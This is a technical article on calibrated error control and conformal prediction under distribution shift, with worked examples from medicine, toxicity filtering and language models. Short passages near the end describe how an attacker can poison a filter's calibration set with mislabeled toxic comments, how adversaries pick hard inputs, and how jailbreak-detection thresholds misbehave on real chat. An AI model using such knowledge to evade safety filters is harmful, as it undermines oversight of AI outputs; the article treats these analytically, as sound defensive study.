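# Calibrated error control under distribution shift

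## What a calibration set guarantees

Calibrated error control is a family of statistical methods for keeping a predictive system's error rate below a limit the user chooses. The system can be any model that turns an input into an answer, such as a classifier that reads medical scans, a language model that answers questions, or a filter that flags abusive comments. Without changing the model, the user collects examples with known correct answers, measures how badly the model does on each, and uses the results to set a threshold. The threshold then determines which answers the system gives, which labels it lists as plausible, or which messages set off an alarm. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) traces the best-known of these methods, conformal prediction, to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman,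 Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999.

The limit holds provided that later cases resemble the examples and the examples are labelled correctly. The first condition can fail when a hospital buys a new scanner or a chatbot's users start asking about other things, and the second when the people labelling the examples make mistakes. A change in the data between calibration and use is a distribution shift. How much harm a shift does depends on what the guarantee covers, and the guarantee is narrower than it sounds.

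The labelled examples form the *calibration set*, and the model must not have seen them in training. The *deployment data*, which many papers call test or target data, are the cases the user later applies the threshold to. A *score* is a number computed for each example, and it is higher when the model's answer looks less reliable. The *target level*, α, is the error rate the user is willing to accept, such as α = 0.10 for 10% errors.

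### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a hospital has a classifier that gives each of several possible diagnoses a probability. The top choice is sometimes wrong, so the hospital wants a list of diagnoses, called a *prediction set*, that contains the right one 90% of the time. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the right one, and the remaining share is miscoverage. Split conformal prediction builds the sets as follows.

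1. Fix the model. Nobody retrains or adjusts it after this point.
2. Take n fresh labelled cases and compute a score for each. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
4. For each new case, compute the score that every possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one. Put into the set all diagnoses whose score is at or below the threshold.

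With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, k is 100 × 0.90 = 90. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, and nine calibration scores lie above it. If the threshold is 0.83, the hospital lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.17.

The n+1 in the formula matters most when the calibration set is small. With 100 cases, the formula gives the 91st smallest score rather than the 90th. With only eight cases, it gives the ninth smallest, which does not exist. The convention is then to set the threshold at infinity. The resulting sets are valid but useless because they all contain every diagnosis.

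The same method works when the answer is a number. The score becomes the distance between the predicted and true values, and the prediction set becomes an interval that extends by the threshold on either side of the prediction. The method is called "split" because it separates training data from calibration data. An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both purposes but has to refit the model for every candidate answer.

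### Why the coverage holds

The proof is a counting argument. The prediction set contains a new case's true diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis has a score no higher than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. We therefore need to find how often a new score is at or below that threshold.

Suppose the new score is ranked with the 99 calibration scores from lowest to highest, with no ties. It is at or below the threshold only if its rank is 90 or lower. Nothing distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases except that it came last, so each of the 100 ranks is equally likely, and the chance of a rank of 90 or lower is 90 in 100. In general the coverage is k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k is rounded up, and at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

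The proof's only assumption is *exchangeability*, which makes the ranks "equally likely". *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this definition. So do cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although each card dealt changes the odds for the next. If deployment cases are harder than calibration cases, the new score takes one of the top ten ranks more than 10% of the time, and coverage falls below 90%.

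Users can also break exchangeability through how they handle the data. If the model was trained on the calibration cases, their scores are too low because the model has partly memorised the answers. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a subtler mistake, in which someone computes thresholds for two models and then keeps the one with smaller errors on the calibration set. The 90% guarantee no longer applies, even if the data are exchangeable, because the model was selected for its performance on the calibration cases and not on the new one.

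The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model produces high scores on the calibration set, which lead to a high threshold and large prediction sets. If the scores are pure noise, each candidate label enters the set about 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, so a ten-way classifier returns about nine labels per case and still has 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that the method's usefulness depends almost entirely on the choice of score, since the score contains nearly all the information the method uses about the problem. Correct coverage alone is therefore not evidence of a good model, and the size of the sets has to be checked as well.

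### What "at most 10% errors" can mean

The probability in the proof is taken jointly over the calibration set and the new case. If a thousand hospitals each drew their own 99 cases, set their own threshold and diagnosed one new patient, about 900 of the thousand prediction sets would contain the right diagnosis. This average guarantee, called "marginal" in the literature, is the only one that exchangeability alone provides.

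A hospital sets one threshold from one calibration set and uses it on many patients. The threshold's long-run coverage is a fixed number that depends on which cases happened to be drawn for calibration. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. With α = 0.1, 99 cases give Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. For 1,000 cases it is Beta(901, 100), with a standard deviation a little under 0.01. Angelopoulos and Bates put typical coverage at n = 1,000 between 0.88 and 0.92, and suggest that this size is adequate for most purposes. Nearly half of calibration sets of that size still give coverage slightly under 90%.

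The coverage of a threshold is the proportion of the population's scores at or below it. On that scale, the calibration scores behave like n numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, so its coverage follows the distribution of the k-th smallest of n such numbers, which is a Beta distribution.

Exchangeability is too weak for this result. Suppose a pool holds exactly 100 cases, and a random 99 of them become the calibration set. The 100 cases are exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds. But once the 99 are known, only one case remains, and the threshold either covers it or does not, so coverage given that calibration set is 0 or 1 rather than close to 0.90.

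A user who wants a guarantee for their particular calibration set can get one by running the same procedure at an error level lower than α. The *failure probability*, δ, is the chance that such a guarantee does not hold. With independent draws, the user chooses the lower level so that, under the Beta distribution, coverage falls below 1−α with probability at most δ. For n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.10, this means taking the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st. At least 90% of calibration sets then give coverage of at least 90%. The reduction in error level is modest at this size, and it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n.

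Neither guarantee extends to subgroups. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups of people, A with 90% of the population and B with 10%. If the prediction sets always cover the true answer for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The guarantee holds but is useless to people in group B. Overall coverage would also drop to 70% if group B grew to 30% of cases, even if coverage within each group stayed the same.

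A simple fix for groups known in advance is to set a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration cases. The rank argument then applies within each group. The same method works when cases are grouped by true label, so a hospital can ask for 95% coverage among patients who have cancer and, separately, among those who do not. Each group needs enough calibration cases, since at α = 0.10 a group with fewer than nine gets an infinite threshold. A cruder option, which needs no list of groups, is to run the ordinary method at 1% miscoverage. This makes the sets larger for everyone, but it ensures that no fixed group with at least a tenth of the population has miscoverage above 10%, even if every error falls in that group.

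A calibration set alone cannot guarantee coverage for each individual input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that promises 1−α coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, must include every possible answer with probability at least 1−α. For 90% coverage, such a method can do no better than a rule that ignores the data and returns all possible answers 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. This is because a calibration set almost never contains the exact input in question, so it cannot rule out that the outcome is unusual there. A guarantee for a particular patient therefore needs further assumptions, such as smoothness, that no calibration set can supply.

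### Errors other than a missing label

A missed label is one kind of error. A program that marks tumours on an image makes another: it can find most of a tumour and miss some of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalise the method to any loss that has an upper limit B and that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the setting that makes the system more cautious as it grows, for instance by marking more pixels as possible tumour. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration cases. The rule is to use

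λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

Suppose each case's loss is between 0 and B and never increases as the threshold rises. If we choose the smallest threshold at which (total calibration loss + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α, the expected loss on a new case exchangeable with the n calibration cases is at most α. Adding B treats the new case as if it has the worst possible loss. Split conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the inequality then allows nine calibration misses, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

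The core of the proof is the same. If the new case's loss were also known, we could find the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n+1 cases is at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at that λ equals the average. The rule's λ̂ is at least as large, because it is computed with the new case's loss set to its maximum. Raising λ never increases the loss, so the expected loss at λ̂ is also at most α. In the tumour experiment, the loss was the fraction of tumour pixels missed on images of gut polyps. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 0.10, the average loss on 781 other images was 0.0987 across 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. Individual splits therefore regularly exceeded the target, which the guarantee permits because it applies only to the average.

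The guarantee depends on the condition that caution never raises the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without it, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with its highest value at the current setting or any more cautious one, then applying the rule as before. This works well only if the loss was nearly monotone to begin with. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two parts. Monotone losses make the chosen setting stable, meaning roughly that one additional case cannot disturb it in a harmful way, and stability yields the guarantee. Procedures that are stable for other reasons can therefore have a guarantee too.

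Limiting a detector's *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases it flags, requires only harmless examples for calibration. Suppose a toxicity filter scores comments higher the more toxic they look. The user collects n harmless comments, takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of their scores as the threshold, and flags any comment that scores above it. A new harmless comment is exchangeable with the collected ones, so the filter flags it with probability at most α. Angelopoulos and Bates applied this method to multilingual comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, and at α = 0.10 the filter caught 70% of the toxic comments.

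Calibration guarantees the 10% limit on false positives, but the 70% catch rate is only a measurement. The calibration set contained no toxic comments, so a weak detector or a new style of abuse lowers the catch rate without changing the false positive rate. The limit applies to the share of harmless comments that are flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. If one comment in a hundred were toxic, 10,000 comments would produce about 70 correct flags and up to 990 false ones.

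### Promises that hold with high probability

Some users would rather accept a small, known chance of a bad threshold than rely on an average over thresholds they will never use. They want the true error rate at the chosen threshold to be at most α with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) gives a method for monotone losses. At each threshold λ, it computes an upper confidence bound that the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. It then picks the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that threshold and all larger ones. The calibration and deployment data must come from the same distribution, but the model's training data can come from a different one.

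*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops the monotonicity condition by treating the problem as hypothesis testing. The user lists a finite number of candidate settings and, for each one, uses the calibration data to compute a p-value for the null hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α. The p-value is small when the observed error rate would be unlikely to be so low under that hypothesis. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the setting. Testing many settings raises the chance of a false certification, so a correction keeps the probability of making even one at most δ. The user can then choose any certified setting, even using the same data to decide.

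The choice of correction strongly affects how low the observed error rate must be for a setting to pass. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings. In fixed sequence testing, the user orders the settings in advance, usually from most to least cautious, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases, α = δ = 0.10, and the p-value is the simplest one, exp(−2n(α − R̂)²), where R̂ is the observed error rate. A setting tested alone then passes only if R̂ is under about 6.6%, and one of 100 settings under Bonferroni passes only if R̂ is under about 4.1%. For plain right-or-wrong errors, an exact binomial calculation is much less conservative and lets a single setting pass with up to 87 errors, the same 87 that lie above the 913th smallest score. Conformal risk control, which guarantees the error rate only on average, would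 accept 99.

### Systems that may withhold an answer

A question-answering system can also control its errors by not answering when its score is high. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the answers it gives. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) credits Chow with characterising the trade-off between error and rejection in 1970. It credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with a 2017 method that holds selective risk below a target with probability at least 1−δ. In this literature "coverage" means the share of questions answered. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also calls that share participation, which avoids confusion with the coverage of prediction sets.

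Selective risk is hard to control because it is a ratio, and its numerator and denominator both depend on the cut-off. Suppose a system gives ten answers, one of them wrong. A stricter cut-off that withholds two correct answers raises the error rate from 10% to 12.5%. Since a stricter cut-off can increase the risk, the theorem behind conformal risk control does not directly apply, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) also notes. The same difficulty arises when a user accepts only an AI annotator's most confident labels and wants to limit the false labelling rate among them.

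The high-probability methods do apply. At a given cut-off, the user counts the calibration questions that the system would answer and the errors among them, then computes an exact binomial upper bound on the error rate. Only answered questions count toward the sample size. At a single cut-off fixed beforehand, with δ = 0.10, a target of 10% requires at least 22 answers without an error, and a target of 1% requires at least 230. A system that answers one question in ten would therefore need about 2,300 labelled questions to certify 1%, even if it made no errors.

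An average guarantee is also possible. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the expected value of A(E − α) is at most zero, where A is 1 if the system answers and E is 1 if the answer is wrong. This replaces a bound on a ratio with a bound on an ordinary average. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* describes a recent method, LEC, that calibrates on a linear constraint of this sort, and reports that it is less conservative than COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds.

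A poor model makes the system answer less often. If its scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones and it errs 30% of the time, no cut-off brings the error rate down to 10%. The procedure then certifies no cut-off, except with probability at most δ, and the system gives no answers. No result of this kind guarantees that the system will answer often. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* found that the earlier work it reviewed maximised or reported participation (how often the system answers) without guaranteeing it together with selective risk, and introduced a requirement that covers both.

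For language models, it also matters what the guarantee counts as an error. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts selective answering with Conformal Language Modeling, which draws several responses and guarantees that the set contains at least one acceptable response. A 90% guarantee for the set does not give a reader 90% assurance about a single response picked from it.

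The guarantee applies to the whole procedure that produced the answers. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves such a guarantee for a system that writes solutions to mathematics problems, translates them into the proof-checking language Lean, and accepts or withholds each one according to the outcome. The theorem requires independent calibration examples from the deployment population, a list of candidate thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels, and a frozen pipeline, from generating candidate answers to searching for proofs. Replacing the language model with a newer version violates the last requirement even if the questions stay the same, so the threshold then needs a new calibration set.

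## Ways in which deployment data can differ from calibration data

A change in the mix of cases can push the error rate at a fixed threshold above its target, even if the model does no worse on any kind of case. Suppose 90% of a hospital's calibration cases are easy and 10% are hard. At the chosen threshold, the prediction sets omit the correct diagnosis for 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, which is the target. If a nearby clinic then starts referring its complicated patients and half of the deployment cases are hard, the error rate rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 30%.

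In this example the error rate is always 5% plus half the share of hard cases, so it can also fall. A hospital that received only easy patients would have a 5% error rate and would list more diagnoses than it needs to. Coverage depends on the share of deployment cases whose true answer scores at or below the threshold. A subtle change in the patients can therefore do more harm than a dramatic one that leaves this share unchanged. The usual names for kinds of shift describe where a change comes from, but they don't determine how far the error rate moves.

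### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of an input x and its true label y can be factored in two equivalent ways, as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y), where the bar means "given". If x is a scan and y is a diagnosis, the first is the chance of seeing that scan times the chance of that diagnosis given the scan. The second is how common the disease is times the chance that it produces such a scan. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the first factorization suits predicting effects from causes, and the second suits predicting causes from effects. Diagnosis is of the second type, since diseases cause symptoms.

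**Covariate shift** changes p(x) but not p(y|x). The hospital's patients might become older, while a patient of a given age with a given scan still has the same chance of each disease. Errors can still rise if, as in an example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), the deployment inputs move towards a region where the label is intrinsically uncertain. Even a model that used the true probabilities would then be wrong more often.

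Under **label shift**, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients in the data have the disease. In January it labels 5% of patients as having pneumonia. If an outbreak is the cause, the disease looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but p(y|x) has changed. Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. A coughing patient has a 0.8% chance of pneumonia when prevalence is 0.1%, and about a 30% chance when it is 5%. Label shift is therefore not a form of covariate shift, which leaves p(y|x) unchanged. The two can coincide if the input fully determines the label, because p(y|x) then cannot change, as *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online deep-learning textbook, points out.

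Some guarantees hold under label shift without any correction. A false positive limit calibrated on harmless comments still holds when toxic comments become more common. Coverage that a hospital has calibrated separately for each disease also holds when the proportions of diseases change. Overall coverage may not, because it was calibrated as an average over the old proportions.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed when inputs cause labels, and a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed when labels cause inputs. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses this definition and gives the example of a pattern of patchy opacity on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled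 bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes label shift in a dengue outbreak, where prevalence should jump while temperature, vomiting and white blood cell counts among dengue patients keep their old distribution. A new variant of a known disease with different symptoms changes p(x|y). If the variant is also spreading, p(y) changes too, so none of the three pure definitions fits. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, expect most real shifts to mix a change in inputs with a change in p(y|x). *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have called pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a model that includes both.

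The problem gets worse if doctors give the variant its own name. The correction that Lipton and colleagues propose requires every deployment label to occur in the earlier data, because it needs examples of how the model behaves on each label. A classifier also can never include the new disease in a prediction set if the disease is not on its list of diagnoses. If 5% of patients had such a disease and coverage for everyone else stayed at 90%, overall coverage would be 85.5%.

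### Changed mixtures and gradual drift

The hospital with easy and hard cases is an example of what Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call a subpopulation shift in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*. The deployment distribution is a weighted sum Σₖ λₖPₖ, where Pₖ is the distribution of cases in group k and λₖ is that group's share. Only the shares λₖ change between calibration and deployment. The error rate is highest when every case comes from the hardest group, which for the hospital means 55% errors.

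A change in the mixture of groups can be any of the three classical kinds of shift, depending on what defines the groups. If the input reveals whether a case is hard, for example because the referral letter lists several illnesses, the change is a covariate shift. If the groups are the diseases themselves, it is a label shift. If the input doesn't show which group a case belongs to, it is a concept shift. For example, two towns might send patients with identical scans but different rates of an illness, so p(y|x) changes when more patients come from one of them.

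*Drift* describes the pace of a change, whichever factor changes. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) uses the word for a distribution that evolves gradually, perhaps in a way that is hard to estimate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the example of disease prevalence that follows the seasons, which is label shift that occurs as drift. Drift is awkward for a fixed threshold because there is no particular date on which the threshold stops working. If the hospital's share of hard cases rose by two percentage points a month, the error rate would rise by one point a month and reach 30% after 20 months. A check that pooled the first five months would find an error rate of 13%, although the rate in the fifth month was already 15%.

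### Calibration sets that never matched

Often the calibration set is unrepresentative from the start, because something other than chance decided which cases got a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. A court that wants to predict whether defendants will miss their trial has outcomes only for those whom a judge released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar gaps in laboratory testing, credit and content moderation. For email filters, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues observe in *ConformalGuard* (2026) that confirmed-legitimate messages come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations, and that each route brings its own selection bias.

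Suppose half of the hospital's patients had been hard cases all along, but easy cases were nine times as likely to get a confirmed diagnosis. The calibration set would be 90% easy cases, and the threshold would seem to give a 10% error rate, but the true rate would be 30% from the first day of deployment.

Whether this can be repaired depends on why some cases got labels. If the choice depended only on recorded features, p(y|x) is the same for labelled and unlabelled cases, and the problem is an ordinary covariate shift. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that adjusting for recorded features does not remove the bias if the choice also depended on something unrecorded that is related to the outcome, such as a doctor's impression of the patient. Simulations in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) illustrate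 the difference by checking whether a model's predicted risks match observed frequencies. When selection depended on recorded features, the check remained accurate but was somewhat less precise. When selection favoured negative cases, a model with perfectly accurate risks appeared to overstate them.

The labellers, or the rule they follow, can also differ between calibration and deployment. This is concept shift because the same input gets a different label, even though nothing in the world has changed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) audited 40 language-model responses that a benchmark's automated judge had marked as harmful, and found that only three met a stricter rule requiring actionable harm. A threshold that limits errors under the looser rule is not guaranteed to limit them under the stricter one. Even one annotator following one rule may be inconsistent.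 Lipton and colleagues mention cognitive-science work in which people classified items differently depending on which other items they saw alongside them. Annotators might therefore judge the same hard case differently in a calibration batch of mostly easy cases than in a deployment batch of mostly hard ones. Labelling mistakes are a separate problem that can distort a threshold even if the rule never changes.

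### A new model behind an old threshold

Changing a model can change the scores to which a threshold applies, even when the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) isolate this effect by keeping the trained model and the task data fixed. They vary only the numerical precision at which the computer stores the model and the *temperature*, which makes the output probabilities sharper or flatter. They define a shift as a difference in score distributions between any two configurations on the same task. The classical kinds of shift don't cover this case, because p(x) and p(y|x) are both unchanged.

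Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8, and each answer's score is one minus its probability. The right answer's score is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.90 includes it. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. This lowers the right answer's probability to about 0.06 and raises its score to 0.94, so the same threshold excludes it.

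Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models with a coverage target of 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, they fixed deployment at low precision and a temperature of 0.5. Calibration under the same settings gave 90.2% coverage, while calibration under the eleven other combinations of settings gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. Mismatched settings can also raise coverage above the target. On DBpedia-14, a text-classification benchmark, average coverage under mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another.

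Calibration that fails because the model was replaced is unusually easy to repair. If the labels describe the inputs, as a confirmed diagnosis describes a patient, the user can run the old calibration cases through the new model and compute a new threshold without any new labels, provided the new model did not train on those cases. If the labels record whether the old model's answers were right, someone has to grade the new model's answers. Bista and colleagues would use a fresh calibration set in either case, and also after a change of prompt.

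### Opponents who choose the inputs

An opponent can make deployment data differ from calibration data even if the population stays the same. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that exchangeability fails if someone picks the queries after seeing the calibration set. In the easy-and-hard example, an opponent who can recognise hard cases and submits only those raises the error rate to 55%. One who can try many inputs and resubmit the failures can push it towards 100%, since even the easy group contains cases the system gets wrong.

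The effect of an attack on a detector depends on which data the attacker changes. Disguising malicious messages doesn't change the false positive rate, but Bista and colleagues point out that tampering with the calibration pool directly undermines the guarantee. Suppose the earlier toxicity filter is calibrated on 99 harmless comments with a 10% limit, and an attacker adds ten toxic comments with very high scores, labelled harmless. The threshold is then the 99th smallest of 109 scores, which is the highest score among the original comments. The filter flags about 1% of harmless comments instead of 10%, and more toxic comments get through.

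### A safety filter moved to real chat

Tehabsim and colleagues studied filters that detect *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. One filter, MTK, compares a prompt's representation inside the language model with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. They set MTK's threshold to give 5% false positives on 200 curated instructions from the Dolly dataset. On harmless prompts from real users, the false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. When they set thresholds using real users' prompts instead, the rate was between 3.2% and 5.4%.

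This is not label shift, since it was the harmless prompts that changed.

The difference between the datasets is covariate shift if both follow the same rule for what counts as harmful. They may not, because one of the study's two real-user datasets, WildChat, has automatically derived labels, and some of the flagged prompts may really have been attacks. Removing the WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers made little difference, which makes mislabeled attacks a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out. Chance is also a weak explanation. A threshold set from 200 prompts can miss its target by luck, but samples of the same size from real users' prompts gave lower rates. Part of the gap probably arises because MTK's harmless reference prompts include other Dolly prompts, which makes it score Dolly prompts as unusually safe.

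Curated prompts can also be harder than real ones. *PGuard* (2026) reports that the variants of its safety filter block 6% to 15% of harmless queries on two benchmarks built to provoke needless refusals, but only 3.7% to 5.1% in real text traffic. A threshold set on such benchmarks would flag fewer harmless real queries than the error limit allows, and would probably miss attacks that a lower threshold would catch.

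### What shows up without new labels

Unlabelled deployment data are usually plentiful, and they reveal some of these changes but not others.

| Change | What moves | What unlabelled data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Frequency of inputs | Different inputs |
| Label shift | Frequency of labels | A different mix of predictions, if each label's inputs look as before |
| Concept shift | Relation of label to input | Possibly nothing |
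| Changed mixture | Shares of the groups | New shares, if the input reveals the group |
| Drift | Any of the above, gradually | The same as for a sudden change, but later |
| Selective labelling | Which cases enter the calibration set | Differences in recorded features only |
| New labelling rule | Labels for the same inputs | Nothing |
| New model or prompt | Scores for the same inputs | Different scores on stored inputs |
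| Opponent | Inputs, on purpose | Odd inputs, unless the opponent imitates normal ones |

Sources disagree about whether detecting label shift requires new labels. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* holds that it requires true labels from before and after deployment. Lipton and colleagues detect it without new labels by comparing the model's predictions on old and new data. Their test assumes that p(x|y) has not changed and requires a classifier whose predictions differ enough between diseases. Under those conditions, the mix of predictions changes if and only if the mix of labels does. But without new labels, nobody can confirm that p(x|y) is unchanged. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, in its setting, the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

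In the coughing example above, an outbreak that raises pneumonia from 0.1% to 5% of patients raises the share who cough from about 10% to 13.5%. A cold winter that makes more people cough without making pneumonia more common could produce the same 13.5%. The unlabelled records are identical in both cases, but a coughing patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia in the outbreak and a 0.8% chance in the cold winter.

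The hospital with easy and hard cases faces the same limit. If it can recognise hard cases from their referral letters, it can count them, find that they are now half of all cases, and calculate an error rate of 30% without confirming any new diagnoses. That calculation assumes that the error rate among hard cases is still 55%. If it had risen to 75%, the overall rate would be 40%, but the count would be the same. To detect such a rise, the hospital has to confirm the diagnoses of some of its new hard cases.

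## How much error a shift of known size can add

A hospital that has confirmed no new diagnoses cannot measure its current error rate, but it can set an upper limit on that rate if it knows how much the new patients differ from the old ones. The usual measure of this difference is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It also equals the smallest share of cases one must replace to turn one distribution into the other.

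### Adding the distance to the target

Take a threshold that the hospital has already set. "The true diagnosis scores above the threshold" is an event, and its probability is the error rate. If that probability is p in the calibration population, then in a deployment population at distance d it is at most p + d, by the definition of d. The value of p depends on which cases happened to enter the calibration set, but on average it is at most α. Averaging over calibration sets gives

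expected error rate in deployment ≤ α + d.

The argument requires the deployment case to be independent of the calibration set, but it holds whether the inputs, the labels or the relation between them changed. For a loss between 0 and B, the limit becomes α + B·d. For a high-probability guarantee, if the true error rate in the calibration population is at most α with probability 1−δ, the true error rate in deployment is at most α + d with the same probability.

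In the hospital with easy and hard cases, the share of hard cases rose from 10% to 50%. This shift replaces 40% of the cases, so d is 0.4 and the bound on the error rate is 50%. The actual error rate is 30%. The bound covers the worst case, in which every replacement turns a correct prediction set into a wrong one. Here, each replacement swaps an easy case, with a 5% chance of error, for a hard one, with a 55% chance, so it adds only half an error on average. If only d is known, no tighter bound is possible, because some shift of that size does raise the error rate to 50%.

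### Why only the scores matter

Whether a prediction set contains the true answer depends on a case only through its score, so the bound still holds if d is the distance between the two distributions of scores. That distance is never larger than the distance between the two distributions of cases, because any event about scores is also an event about cases.

The distance between the scores can be far smaller than the distance between the data. Suppose a new scanner prints its maker's name in the corner of every image, and the classifier ignores that corner. No new image matches an old one, so the distance between the images is 1 and a bound based on it gives no guarantee. The scores have not changed, so the distance between them is 0 and coverage stays the same. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, stress this point for data with many features.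 Two such datasets can be extremely far apart, but the scores reduce each case to a single number and are unaffected by drift in features that the model does not use.

For the easy and hard cases, the distance between the old and new score distributions is 0.4 times the distance between the easy and hard score distributions. The distance between easy and hard is at least 0.5, because 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones exceed the threshold, and it is at most 1. The distance between old and new is therefore between 0.2 and 0.4, and the bound based on it is between 30% and 50%.

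All this assumes that one model computes both sets of scores. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's worst mismatch of settings, coverage was 50.8% instead of 90%, so the two score distributions must have been at least about 0.39 apart, even though the questions were the same.

### Calibration cases of different ages

Calibration data often come from many months or places, some of which resemble the present more than others. Barber and colleagues give a bound for this situation. The user assigns each calibration case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 before looking at the data, and divides it by one plus the sum of all the weights to get a normalised weight w̃ᵢ. The threshold is the smallest score q for which the calibration cases at or below q have a total normalised weight of at least 1−α. The extra one in the denominator belongs to the new case, whose score the method treats as infinite. If all weights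 are 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The theorem states that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ·dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of two lists of scores. The first contains the calibration scores followed by the new case's score, and the second is the same list after case i and the new case have traded places.

The proof extends the rank argument. In any list of scores, those above the list's weighted 1−α quantile hold at most α of the total weight. If swapping the new case with any case i left the distribution unchanged, the new case would land among those high scores with probability at most α. A swap that changes the distribution by dᵢ adds at most dᵢ to that probability, and taking the weighted average over i gives the bound.

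For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between case i's distribution and the new case's, because swapping the two cases changes the distribution at two positions. The simple limit α + d is therefore tighter than the weighted bound when the whole calibration set comes from one distribution. The weighted bound is useful when some cases are closer to the present than others.

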